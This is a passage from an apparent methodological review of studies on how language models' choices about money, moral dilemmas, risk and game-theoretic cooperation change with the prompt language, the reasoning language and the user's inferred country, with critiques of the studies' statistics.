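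The direction of the shift also depends on the task. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, the models mostly favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower marks in low-resource languages. So weak command of a language can bias answers systematically, but a researcher can't assume in which direction.

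Subtracting each language's average score reduced the average gap in pass rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. A study of choices can't use this correction directly, because it would remove the average differences between languages that the study is meant to measure. The study could instead use separate questions with known answers to estimate the model's general tendency to say yes in each language, and subtract that.

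### Checking that the model understands

The simplest check is to ask the model, in Malay, which sum is larger, which comes first and how many months separate them. Asking in a fresh conversation keeps the check from influencing the choice. These simple questions are worth including because da Silva and Eicher found the largest gaps between languages on questions about finding or reorganising information stated in the text, rather than on those that required the most interpretation. But a model that reports the sums correctly when asked may still ignore them when it chooses.

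To test whether the model uses the information it is given, a question can include a dominated option, which is worse than the other option in some respect and better in none. For example, the model might choose between 1,000 tokens and 1,300 tokens on the same date. If guessing is the only source of mistakes, the lapse rate (the share of answers that are guesses) is twice the share of answers that pick the worse option, because a random guess between two options picks the worse one half the time.

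Goli and Singh's results show why that assumption needs checking. GPT-3.5 picked the larger of two sums on the same date 74% of the time, which implies a lapse rate of 52%. At that rate, guessing alone would have led it to choose the later sum in at least 26% of the problems about patience, but it chose the later sum in only 22%. In Russian it chose the later sum in 6.6%, which implies a lapse rate of at most 13%. Either GPT-3.5 guessed more on the easier problem, or some of its mistakes there were not guesses.

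KC created dominated options from ordinary text by damaging a good answer. The program cut or shuffled sentences, changed numbers, removed names or added repetitions, and the model chose between the original and the damaged copy. It chose the original 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. This method needs no human labels, but the pairs in each language all came from the first ten texts, and shuffling a text doesn't test whether the model understands a trade-off between money and time.

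Reversing the order of the options helps explain the mistakes. If there were no ties, KC's accuracies and order-consistency rates (63% in English and 48% in Swahili) imply that in English the model never preferred the damaged copy in both orders, but in Swahili it did so for about 8% of the pairs. All the English mistakes would then have depended on position, while some of the Swahili ones would reflect a stable preference for the damaged copy. Li and colleagues found that position bias also varies between languages.

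A model can choose consistently across orders without understanding the problem, for example by always picking the bigger number and ignoring the dates. A model that does understand the problem may still choose inconsistently if it is indifferent between the options, because two draws would then agree only half the time even without position bias. The reversal test is therefore most informative on problems with an obvious answer.

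With a credible estimate of λ, the researcher can undo the effect of guessing on the observed share s:

p = (s − λ/2) / (1 − λ)

If the lapse rate is assumed to be 40%, the correction raises an observed share of 68% to 80%. If the lapse rate is really 30%, the correct figure is 76%. Even when the lapse rate is known exactly, dividing by 0.6 makes the standard error two-thirds larger. The correction is useful for seeing whether guessing could explain a result, but it shouldn't replace the observed share.

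### Comparing at equal competence

It is safer to compare languages in which the model passes the checks equally often. The five proprietary models in *HealMed* would be better candidates than Qwen3-32B, though medical accuracy doesn't guarantee that they handle choices equally well. Researchers can also compare models in the same language. If a model that reads Swahili well and one that reads it badly show the same language effect, poor comprehension is a less likely explanation. If only the weaker reader shows it, poor comprehension becomes a more likely explanation, although the models will also differ in their training. A model may not choose differently in a low-resource language. On trolley problems, models have matched people's judgments about as closely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

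Keeping only the answers or problems that pass a check can create a new bias. If a model passes more often in Swahili on generous offers, where the difference between the sums is more obvious, too many of the remaining Swahili answers will be about offers it tends to accept. Including a constant for each problem in the analysis corrects that imbalance, but it doesn't help if passing is related to the choice within a problem. On some draws the model may attend closely to the sums, making it more likely both to pass the check and to wait. Discarding the failures then raises the proportion of choices to wait, and the size of the increase depends on how often the model fails in each language. It is better to run the checks on separate problems, decide in advance which languages qualify, and keep all the choices in those languages. A study that excludes individual answers should report the results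 with and without them.

Caciolai and colleagues measured how much such a selection can change a conclusion. They examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed tasks in other languages that it could do in English. Among tasks that it solved in all three English attempts and in no attempt in the other language, translation errors caused about 55% of the failures and the model's own errors about 33%. When they included tasks that it sometimes solved and weighted failures by how often they occurred, the model's own errors became the larger cause, at 55.4%, compared with 34.5% for translation errors.

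Those translation errors are one reason why resource level is hard to study on its own. Translators, human or automatic, may also do worse in languages with little text, so the model often gets a worse translation in the languages it knows less well. A language's script and ancestry also tend to vary with its resource level. The highest-scoring languages in Zhou and colleagues' study include Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, none of which uses the Latin alphabet. Of the study's 23 languages, 15 are Indo-European, so they are far from independent cases.

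Closely related languages allow a fairer comparison. Ukrainian and Russian belong to the same family and use similar alphabets, but Ukrainian has less web text. The reward models scored Ukrainian higher (0.21 against 0.07), while the judges scored the two almost equally. Indonesian doesn't fit the pattern, because the reward models scored it lower than German (−0.38 against −0.13) even though it has a lower resource class in Zhou and colleagues' list. Both languages use the Latin alphabet. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, judges were more accurate in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more web text, so closeness to English may matter separately from the amount of text.

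## Separating the language read, the language of reasoning and the guess about the user

A model can pass every comprehension check in Malay and still choose the later payment more often than it does in English. The language could affect the choice in three ways. The model may read the problem differently, for example if the Malay wording makes the later payment sound more certain. It may reason differently, because it writes its reasoning in Malay and each sentence makes some arguments more likely to follow than others. Or it may infer from the Malay text that the user lives in Malaysia, and choose what it predicts would suit someone there.

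An ordinary comparison of Malay with English simultaneously changes the language the model reads, the language it reasons in and its guess about the user. A better translation might fix a problem with the first, reasoning in a fixed language might fix one with the second, and asking where the user lives might fix one with the third.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie independently vary the language a model reads and the language it reasons in. The model receives a moral dilemma in English or Chinese and a separate instruction to reason in English or Chinese, which makes four conditions. In each dilemma, a narrator describes a conflict, and the model must judge whether the narrator acted wrongly. The researchers used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese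 test of moral judgement, and had language models translate each set into the other language.

The study tested thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, but only nine completed all four conditions. Of the other four, two did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and two produce no separate reasoning text.

Let Y(s, t) be the share of dilemmas in which a model condemns the narrator, where s is the input language (the language of the dilemma) and t is the reasoning language. The two effects are

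Input effect = ½ × [|Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)|]

Reasoning effect = ½ × [|Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)|]

The first formula changes the language of the dilemma but keeps the reasoning language the same, and the second does the reverse. The table shows the share of narrators that three of the models condemned.

| Dilemma / reasoning | English / English | English / Chinese | Chinese / English | Chinese / Chinese |
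|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5, Reddit set | 54.9% | 33.7% | 57.4% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Reddit set | 43.4% | 30.3% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Reddit set | 42.7% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Ernie 4.5, Chinese set | 45.1% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 31.5% |

On the Reddit set, Ernie's reasoning effect is ½ × (21.2 + 26.5), or 23.9 points, and its input effect is 2.7 points. Across the nine models, Li, Kang and De Bie report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 on the Reddit set, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese set. Reasoning in Chinese usually made the verdicts milder.

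To find out what had changed, they rated how strongly each dilemma involved considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority, and fitted

ln[P(condemn) / P(acquit)] = β₀ + Σ β_d × M_d

M_d is the rating on consideration d, β_d is the weight the model gives it, and β₀ is the model's general severity. The weights kept nearly the same order in all four conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), but β₀ changed. Ernie's β₀ fell from +0.22 with English throughout to −0.94 with Chinese throughout. This suggests that the models applied similar priorities across conditions but different thresholds for blame. The ratings are a weak point, because five language models supplied them and their median agreed only modestly with two human raters (between 0 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

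The translations don't seem to explain the result. When the study replaced the Chinese versions of the Reddit dilemmas with Google's translations, the language of reasoning had an average effect of 7.8 points across eight models, and the input language had an average effect of 3.4. But the gap between the two effects comes entirely from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. In the other five models, both effects average 3.3 points. With Google's translations, the average shift between using English throughout and using Chinese throughout fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, although this change was not statistically significant.

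### Average shifts and changed verdicts

Because the formulas use absolute values, they give a positive effect even when there is only noise. Suppose that a change of language flips 16% of the verdicts on 1,048 dilemmas at random, equally often in each direction. The net shift would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points and an average absolute size of 1.0 point. A good part of the smaller effects could be such noise.

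Absolute values can also hide an interaction. If a model condemned 35% of narrators in both matched conditions and 50% in both mixed ones, the formulas would give an effect of 15 points for each language. Yet neither language would make the model harsher on average. It would be harsher only when the languages were mixed. Signed averages and the interaction Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, CN) + Y(EN, EN) would show this.

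The rates in the paper's appendix do not reproduce its headline figures. With the formulas above, they give effects of 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the input language on the Reddit set, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese set. Most of the excess over the headline figures on the Reddit set comes from Grok, GPT-OSS and GLM, whose printed rates are higher in both mixed conditions than in both matched ones. Grok's rates can hardly be right, because they differ by 19 points between reasoning languages, although the paper reports that only 12% of Grok's verdicts changed. The reasoning language has the larger average effect in every version of the figures, but "twice as large" is a rough estimate.

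The input language and the reasoning language have more similar effects when measured by how many verdicts change than by the average shift in severity. On the Reddit set, changing the input language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese set, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. The average shifts differ more because, on the Reddit set, about two-thirds of the flips between English and Chinese reasoning went towards leniency, whereas the flips caused by the input language were more evenly split between lenient and severe. The reasoning language therefore matters more for auditing a model's overall severity, but a user with one dilemma is about as likely to get a different verdict from either change. The study ran each condition only once, at temperature 0, so there is no way to tell how many verdicts would have flipped without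 a change of language.

### What an instruction to reason in Chinese also does

The instruction in this experiment described the model as a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so it set a language and also suggested an identity.

When Ernie was given the Chinese set of dilemmas in Chinese and told to reason in English, it never did. But it condemned 43.6% of narrators under that instruction, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning cannot explain that 12-point difference, so the instruction must have changed the verdicts in some other way. Without Ernie and the two other models that often ignored the instruction, the reasoning effect falls to 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the input language.

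Li, Kang and De Bie also told three models to answer in Chinese while keeping the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. With only 30 dilemmas, these reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for the others, so they are weak evidence of how much of the effect comes from identity.

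The Chinese reasoning was also shorter, with about a quarter as many characters as the English. Some of this is because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, but the models may also have deliberated less. Milder verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. A study could separate the effects of length and language by comparing texts of similar content length, or by asking for short and long reasoning within one language.

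A second experiment with the same design found much larger effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the model's side was already winning, and the launch rate fell from 93% when the prompt and reasoning were both in English to 7% when both were in Japanese. The rate was 37% with an English prompt and Japanese reasoning, and 80% with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning. On average, then, switching the reasoning to Japanese lowered the rate by 65 points, and switching the prompt lowered it by 22. The paper attributes the effect to the reasoning language alone, but when the model reasoned in Japanese, changing the prompt from English to Japanese still lowered the rate from 37% to 7%, a larger drop than chance would easily produce with 30 runs per condition.

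In that experiment, the instruction about which language to reason in also affected the model's choice. Without any instruction about reasoning, the model launched in 40% of English runs. Telling it to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93%, nearly as large a change as switching the reasoning from English to Japanese produced. A sound design therefore needs a condition with no instruction about reasoning.

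A model may decide before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that choose whether to call a software tool. They could often predict the choice from a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that state, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. An instruction about language comes before the reasoning, so it could likewise change the decision first and the reasoning afterwards.

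A researcher could instead train a model to reason in a particular language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes several such efforts, including one in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little reported loss of performance. Training removes the need for an instruction about identity, but it may change other things about the model. With an open-weight model, a researcher could also insert the same reasoning text in English and in translation, then let the model give only the final answer. If the choice still changed, the cause would be the language of the reasoning text or an error in its translation.

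### What the language suggests about the user

In one dilemma, the administrator of a discussion platform deleted every thread about a controversial public figure. The model called this censorship when everything was in English, but approved of it when everything was in Chinese, explaining that social media management in China emphasises a clean cyberspace. The dilemma doesn't mention China, so the model inferred the setting from the language.

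If a model guesses a country before it chooses, its choice share in language l is

p(l) = Σ P(c | l) × p(l, c)

where P(c | l) is the probability that it assumes country c, and p(l, c) is its choice share once it has assumed that country. Suppose a model recommends a private pension to 70% of users in the United States and 40% of users in China, in either language. If English makes it assume the United States 80% of the time and China 20%, its share in English is 64%. If Chinese makes it assume China 90% of the time, its share in Chinese is 43%. The 21-point difference comes entirely from the guess, and it should disappear when the prompt states the country.

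Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured the guess about the user. They gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in both English and Chinese, with three versions of the system instructions. The prompts didn't name a country. One bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed, and a second annotator agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150 answers.

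When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed the United States in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and China in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Most of the remaining Chinese answers named no country rather than a different one. Without added instructions, the models hedged more, and those developed in the United States assumed US rules in 29% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese answers. The effect had the same direction in all seven models under all three instructions, but its size is less certain. For the four US models under the single-answer instruction, Chinese prompts raised the share of answers assuming China by 58 percentage points, with an interval from 20 to 85.

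The language of a prompt does not always lead to a local answer, though. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, all with answers that depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. Outside English, half of the responses included the American answer, about twice what coincidence would produce. Often the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. This helps explain why Wang and Suresh, who recorded only the main framework, rarely found American rules in Chinese answers. When several countries share a language, the models favoured the more populous ones, so a Spanish prompt is more likely to produce the answer for Mexico than the one for Honduras.

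### Stating the country

The natural design crosses the prompt language with a statement such as "I live in Turkey". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, used it for questions with a locally correct answer, such as which of two names is more common. They compared

P(correct | English, country stated) − P(correct | local language, no country)

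The gap was 20 to 37 percentage points for four Gemma and Llama models, and smaller in the larger model of each family. The models could produce the local answers but often did not when the language was the only cue. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, greatly reduced the gap. A Malay version of a choice about money that uses ringgit may therefore give the model a cue to the country as well as the amount.

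*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) also found that stating the user's country influenced advice on personal dilemmas more than changing the language did. Three models advised users from ten countries on matters such as arranged marriage, and two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When both versions stated the country, switching from English to the local language changed the score by −0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, +0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and +0.09 for GPT-5.4. Only the Claude and Gemini changes were individually significant, and they would be borderline at best after correction for testing three models. This is weak evidence that language still matters when the country is stated.

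Surveys of values support the same conclusion. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages. They found that asking for a country's cultural perspective brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than using its language did. Combining the two worked no better than asking for the perspective in English.

But naming a country does more than reduce the model's uncertainty about the user. Veselovsky and colleagues found that it made stories more alike and more stereotyped. In Jeripity Venkata's study, models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than survey answers from Japan would suggest. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared three ways of introducing the country: telling a model where the user is from, asking it to play someone from that country, and asking how people there would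 answer. These prompts gave different results, and some moved the model's answers further from those of people in that country.

### A native speaker who answers in English

Researchers sometimes avoid translation by asking a model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of another language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu tested whether this produces the same advice as using the language itself. They asked eight models 600 questions, in English and 12 other languages, about conflicts with friends, relatives, partners and colleagues. Each model wrote advice and also chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and redirecting the conflict, for example through mediation or compromise.

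| Condition | Confront | Withdraw | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |

Using the other language reduced confrontation by 5.3 points, while the persona reduced it by only 1.8. Still, languages with more confrontation in one condition often had more in the other. The persona also produced advice that sounded warmer but gave less help in planning what to do. The main findings held when Won and Hu reworded the persona and when they kept only the translations closest to the originals.

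This suggests that an imagined identity accounts for only part of the language effect. It does not show how much of the rest comes from the language read and how much from the language of reasoning, because the native-language condition changed both. A persona may also differ from the guess a model makes about the user from Korean text alone. Claims about a model's answers to Korean-speaking users should therefore be based on its answers to Korean prompts.

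### When a model should adapt

Whether a different answer is a fault depends on what the model can infer about the problem from the language. The correct emergency number depends on where the caller is, and a Spanish prompt makes some countries more likely than others. But 911 works in Mexico and not in Spain, so the model has reason to ask where the user is, or to name the country it assumes, rather than pick one silently. Wang and Suresh recommend this for questions about taxes, employment and public services. Immigrants and international students often ask about local rules in a language that the country's institutions don't use.

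If a problem asks a model to choose for itself between 1,000 tokens in one month and 3,000 in thirteen months, the language provides no relevant information, so choosing differently in another language is inconsistent. If the model is advising someone, that person's circumstances and preferences matter, but the language is poor evidence of either. Two users who report the same income, needs and attitude to waiting should get the same recommendation in Malay and English.

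Moral and family dilemmas are harder to classify. Local expectations can affect how an action will be received, so advice about an argument with parents may reasonably depend on where the family lives. But describing the same family's quarrel in Chinese is not in itself a reason to judge the family more leniently. Li, Kang and De Bie leave open whether developers should aim for consistency or adaptation. Researchers can test for a language effect by stating the location and the relevant customs in every version. If the answers still differ by language, missing information about location or customs can't explain the difference, and a developer who wants to keep it needs another justification.

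### Do models work in English internally?

If a model turned every prompt into English internally, we might expect its choices to differ little between languages. Researchers look for signs of this in the numbers a model computes at each layer. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what word the model would produce if it stopped there. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that English-like forms of content words often appear before the words of the target language. It also found that directions derived from English steered non-English sentences more effectively than directions derived from the target language. The researchers conclude that models decide in a space close to English.

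*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) argues that models use concepts that belong to no particular language. It uses activation patching, which copies a model's internal numbers from one run into another. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) applies this method to translation prompts, such as one asking for the English for the Spanish *molino* ("mill"). The numbers copied in come from a run about a different word. If the model then outputs that other word's meaning, but in the language the current prompt asks for, it represents the concept and the output language at least partly separately.

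The two views are partly compatible. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that, in Llama 3 8B, languages occupy separate regions in the first and last layers and move towards a shared, English-centred region in the middle, although Japanese and Korean do not fully converge. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that correct answers emerge through the layers in a similar way in every language, with high-resource languages closest to English. The methods are also open to question, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines whether different techniques for identifying an internal language agree when applied to the same internal states.

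Even if a model's middle layers were shared across languages, it might still choose differently in each one. Its last layers differ by language, and if it reasons before answering, its answer can depend on the sentences it has written in Malay or Japanese. Most of this research also uses words or factual questions, which have correct answers, rather than close choices between two acceptable options.

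Veselovsky and colleagues show a more direct link to behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, they calculated how the internal numbers changed when a prompt stated the user's country. Adding the same change to the internal numbers for other prompts made the answers more local without naming the country, and it worked across languages and tasks. A researcher with an open-weight model could therefore vary the country it assumes without changing the language or wording of a decision problem.

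## Choices about money, risk and cooperation

*Cash or Comfort?* tested how six models from 2024 and 2025 weigh a user's time against money. Each model decided, for a user who had arrived at an appointment, whether to accept a partial refund in return for waiting another 60 minutes. The researchers offered 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each at temperature 1, and asked for a yes or no. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and defined the model's price as the sum it would accept half the time. The table gives these prices for the original English prompt, an English prompt in which the user asks for help in the first person, and three translations.

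| Price of a 60-minute wait (€) | English | English, first person | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
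| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

The paper calls the language changes by far the most prominent of the ten it tested, and its averages support this. The mean price rose from €4.56 in English to €336 in Chinese, while no change within English raised it above €8.48. But the averages count every "over 1,000" as exactly 1,000, so Llama's and Mixtral's refusals account for almost the whole rise. The median model's price doubled in French and roughly tripled in Chinese. Switching to the first person changed Gemini's price more than any language did, and changed DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's about as much as the language that affected each of them most. Language was clearly the strongest influence only for Llama, Mixtral and Claude.

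The published uncertainties come from resampling the answers to one text per language, so they leave out the effect of wording, which can be large. Gemini once switched from yes to no, even at temperature 0, when a single space in the prompt changed. Llama's refusal of €1,000 in Chinese could also reflect a general tendency to say no in that language rather than a high price for waiting. Offering money for no wait would test this, but some models refused such offers even in English and, when asked why, often called them suspicious. DeepSeek and GPT-4o stopped refusing these offers when they reasoned before answering, so the control could work for those two.

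### Lotteries in English and Chinese

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini answer as real survey respondents, 997 from Hong Kong and 145 from Nanjing. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, education, income and city, in English or Chinese, and the model chose between two options in each of nine or ten lottery problems. Both versions named the city, so a difference between them can't be due to the model guessing where the person lives.

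The study measured risk aversion with the utility function

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where x is the prize. A person with r = 0 cares only about average winnings, and a higher r means more caution. Song and colleagues report significant differences between the languages and conclude that Chinese prompts took both models further from the real respondents. The last column of the table puts the average r for each language into the formula and counts the problems on which the preferred option would change.

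| Model and city | People's r | English | Chinese | Choices that would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-4o, Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 2 of 10 |
| o1-mini, Hong Kong | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0 of 9 |
| o1-mini, Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0 of 10 |

Only GPT-4o's difference in Nanjing matters much. The Nanjing problems offer a safer lottery that pays 2 or 1.6 and a riskier one that pays 3.85 or 0.1, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. The English estimate implies choosing the riskier lottery once that chance reaches 60%, compared with 80% for the Chinese estimate. In Hong Kong, anyone with an r above about 1.36 prefers the sure amount in all nine problems, so it is hard to distinguish 1.620 from 1.654 based on the choices.

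The small differences probably reached significance because of how the study tested them. It modelled r as a constant plus weighted terms for age, gender, education and income, then ran a paired t-test across respondents. If each respondent's r is a fitted value from that equation, the test measures how much the values vary with demographics and ignores the error in the equation. With 997 respondents, almost any gap would then be significant. The study also asked each question three times and kept the majority answer, which exaggerates differences. If a model picks the riskier lottery 40% of the time in English and 60% in Chinese, that lottery will be the majority answer about 35% of the time in English and 65% in Chinese.

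### Bargaining in three Indian languages

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt in English and changed only the language of the conversation. An added line told the models, for example, that they "speak and bargain only in" Hindi. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku played three games against one another in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. Each of the twelve ordered pairings played each game thirty times in each language, for a total of 4,320 games.

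In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Sinha and colleagues later reran this game with the added line written in the bargaining language. An asterisk marks a significant difference from English after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Ultimatum game | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
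| Acceptance, line in English | 93.1% | 84.4%* | 88.3% | 86.7%* |
| Acceptance, line in the bargaining language | 91.9% | 75.3%* | 83.7%* | 68.9%* |
| First offer, line in English | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0* |
| First offer, line in the bargaining language | 42.8 | 44.6* | 46.0* | 41.1 |
| Extra turns compared with English, line in English | | +0.55* | +0.49* | +0.59* |
| Extra turns compared with English, line in the bargaining language | | −0.36* | −0.30* | −0.17* |

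The lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi is the most reliable result, since it also appeared in two further reruns with reworded English lines. The other results are less consistent. Punjabi first offers were significantly lower than English ones in only two of the four versions, and the effect on the length of the negotiation changed sign. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless write that the native-language version shows no systematically different trends.

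Language made little difference in the other two games. The buyer and seller split the gains about equally well in every language, and haggling took significantly longer than in English only in Punjabi. When players exchanged resources, they traded more in all three Indian languages (about 18.7 units, compared with 16.1 in English). Sinha and colleagues describe this as richer exploration, but the players ended up with the same totals as in English. Their appendix lists 39 comparisons with English across the three games, and 29 were not significant, including every comparison of what the players earned.

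All these tests pool the games from the twelve pairings as if they were independent. A nine-point drop in acceptance could therefore come from just one or two models, and comparing the languages within each pairing would show whether it did. The English games also lacked the added line, including its closing instruction to negotiate accordingly, so the comparison changes the instructions as well as the language. A line telling the models to bargain only in English would have fixed this.

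### Contributing to a common pool

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, studied a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In each of ten rounds, three copies of a model decide whether to keep 10 units or put them in a pool. The game multiplies the pool by r, which here is 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and divides it equally. A player's payoff is

r × (total contributions) / 3 − (own contribution)

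A player who contributes 10 units gets back 10r/3, or 6.7 when r is 2. The player then loses 3.3, while the group as a whole gains 10.

The models generally contributed less in Vietnamese, where cooperation also collapsed faster in the early rounds. The gap was widest for GPT-4o when the prompt described it as cooperative, but it never contributed in either language when described as selfish. Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap was between those of GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

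Huynh and colleagues argue that the differences must be real because they persist after averaging over runs. But they had only 10 runs per condition for Mistral, 8 for Claude and 6 for GPT-4o. The three players in a run react to one another, so each run is close to a single observation. If players in the same run all behave alike and they cooperate in half the runs, a cooperation rate estimated from six runs has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The pattern for GPT-4o may well be real, but testing it requires treating runs as clusters.

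The software for these experiments came from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which had used it to run repeated prisoner's dilemmas in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. *FAIRGAME* tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. It varied how much both players gain by cooperating, whether they knew the number of rounds, and whether each had a cooperative or selfish persona, and ran each configuration ten times. The paper reports that outcomes depend on both the model and the language. Its ranking of models by sensitivity is harder to interpret because each model ran at its provider's default temperature. This was 0.3 for Mistral and 1.0 for GPT-4, so Mistral's answers would vary less for that reason alone.

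### Ten thousand prisoner's dilemmas

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* used the same templates for a much larger experiment. For ten rounds, two copies of a model play suspects under interrogation, and each tries to keep its own penalties low. The table shows the penalties for one round, with the player's own listed first.

| | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
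| Player defects | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Player cooperates | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

The study multiplied all four penalties by a scale λ, which took ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. It tested each value with five languages, five models and the four possible pairings of a cooperative or selfish persona. It ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The models were mostly small or fast versions from 2025 and 2026, and none was among the leading models at the end of 2026.

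Changing λ should have no effect. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating rather than defecting adds

λ × [2q + 10(1 − q)] − λ × [6(1 − q)] = λ × (4 − 2q)

to a player's expected penalty. The factor λ makes this cost larger or smaller but never changes its sign, so whatever was best at one scale is best at all of them. The same holds for totals over ten rounds. Most experiments on prompts have no such benchmark, because a new persona or story could give a model a legitimate reason to choose differently.

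The prediction of zero assumes that the model cares only about the penalties and makes no random errors. With a fixed noise parameter, a selfish player would defect about half the time when λ is tiny and almost always when it is large. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 instead cooperated more as the penalties grew.

The next table compares cooperation at the smallest and largest scales. Because the agents were split evenly between two personas, the figures for each persona can be calculated from the published averages and persona effects.

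| Model | All agents | Cooperative persona | Selfish persona | Range over all ten scales (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% → 40% | 30% → 51% | 51% → 30% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% → 65% | 35% → 70% | 52% → 60% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% → 68% | 62% → 80% | 96% → 57% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% → 41% | 3% → 13% | 93% → 69% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% → 87% | 5% → 75% | 50% → 98% | 63.6 |

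The statistics support the claim that scale matters. The two players react to each other and models tend to repeat their own last move, so the study resampled and clustered whole games instead of single decisions. A range can't be negative, so chance alone can produce a positive one. To check for this, the study shuffled the scale labels among games 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. For every model, a range as large as the real one was unlikely under shuffling (p = 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005 for the others). A repeat of four of Gemini's conditions came within four points of the original results.

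### Why the models moved in opposite directions

Averaging over the models hides much of the effect, because six of the ten pairs of models have negatively correlated curves. The table shows that agents with the cooperative persona cooperated more at the largest scale than at the smallest in all five models. Agents with the selfish persona cooperated less in Claude, Gemini and Qwen, but more in GPT and Grok. In Claude the two changes cancel, so the average is almost constant even though the two personas completely swap their levels of cooperation. The curves are uneven between these end points. For example, Grok cooperated 91% of the time at λ = 2 but 65% at λ = 100.

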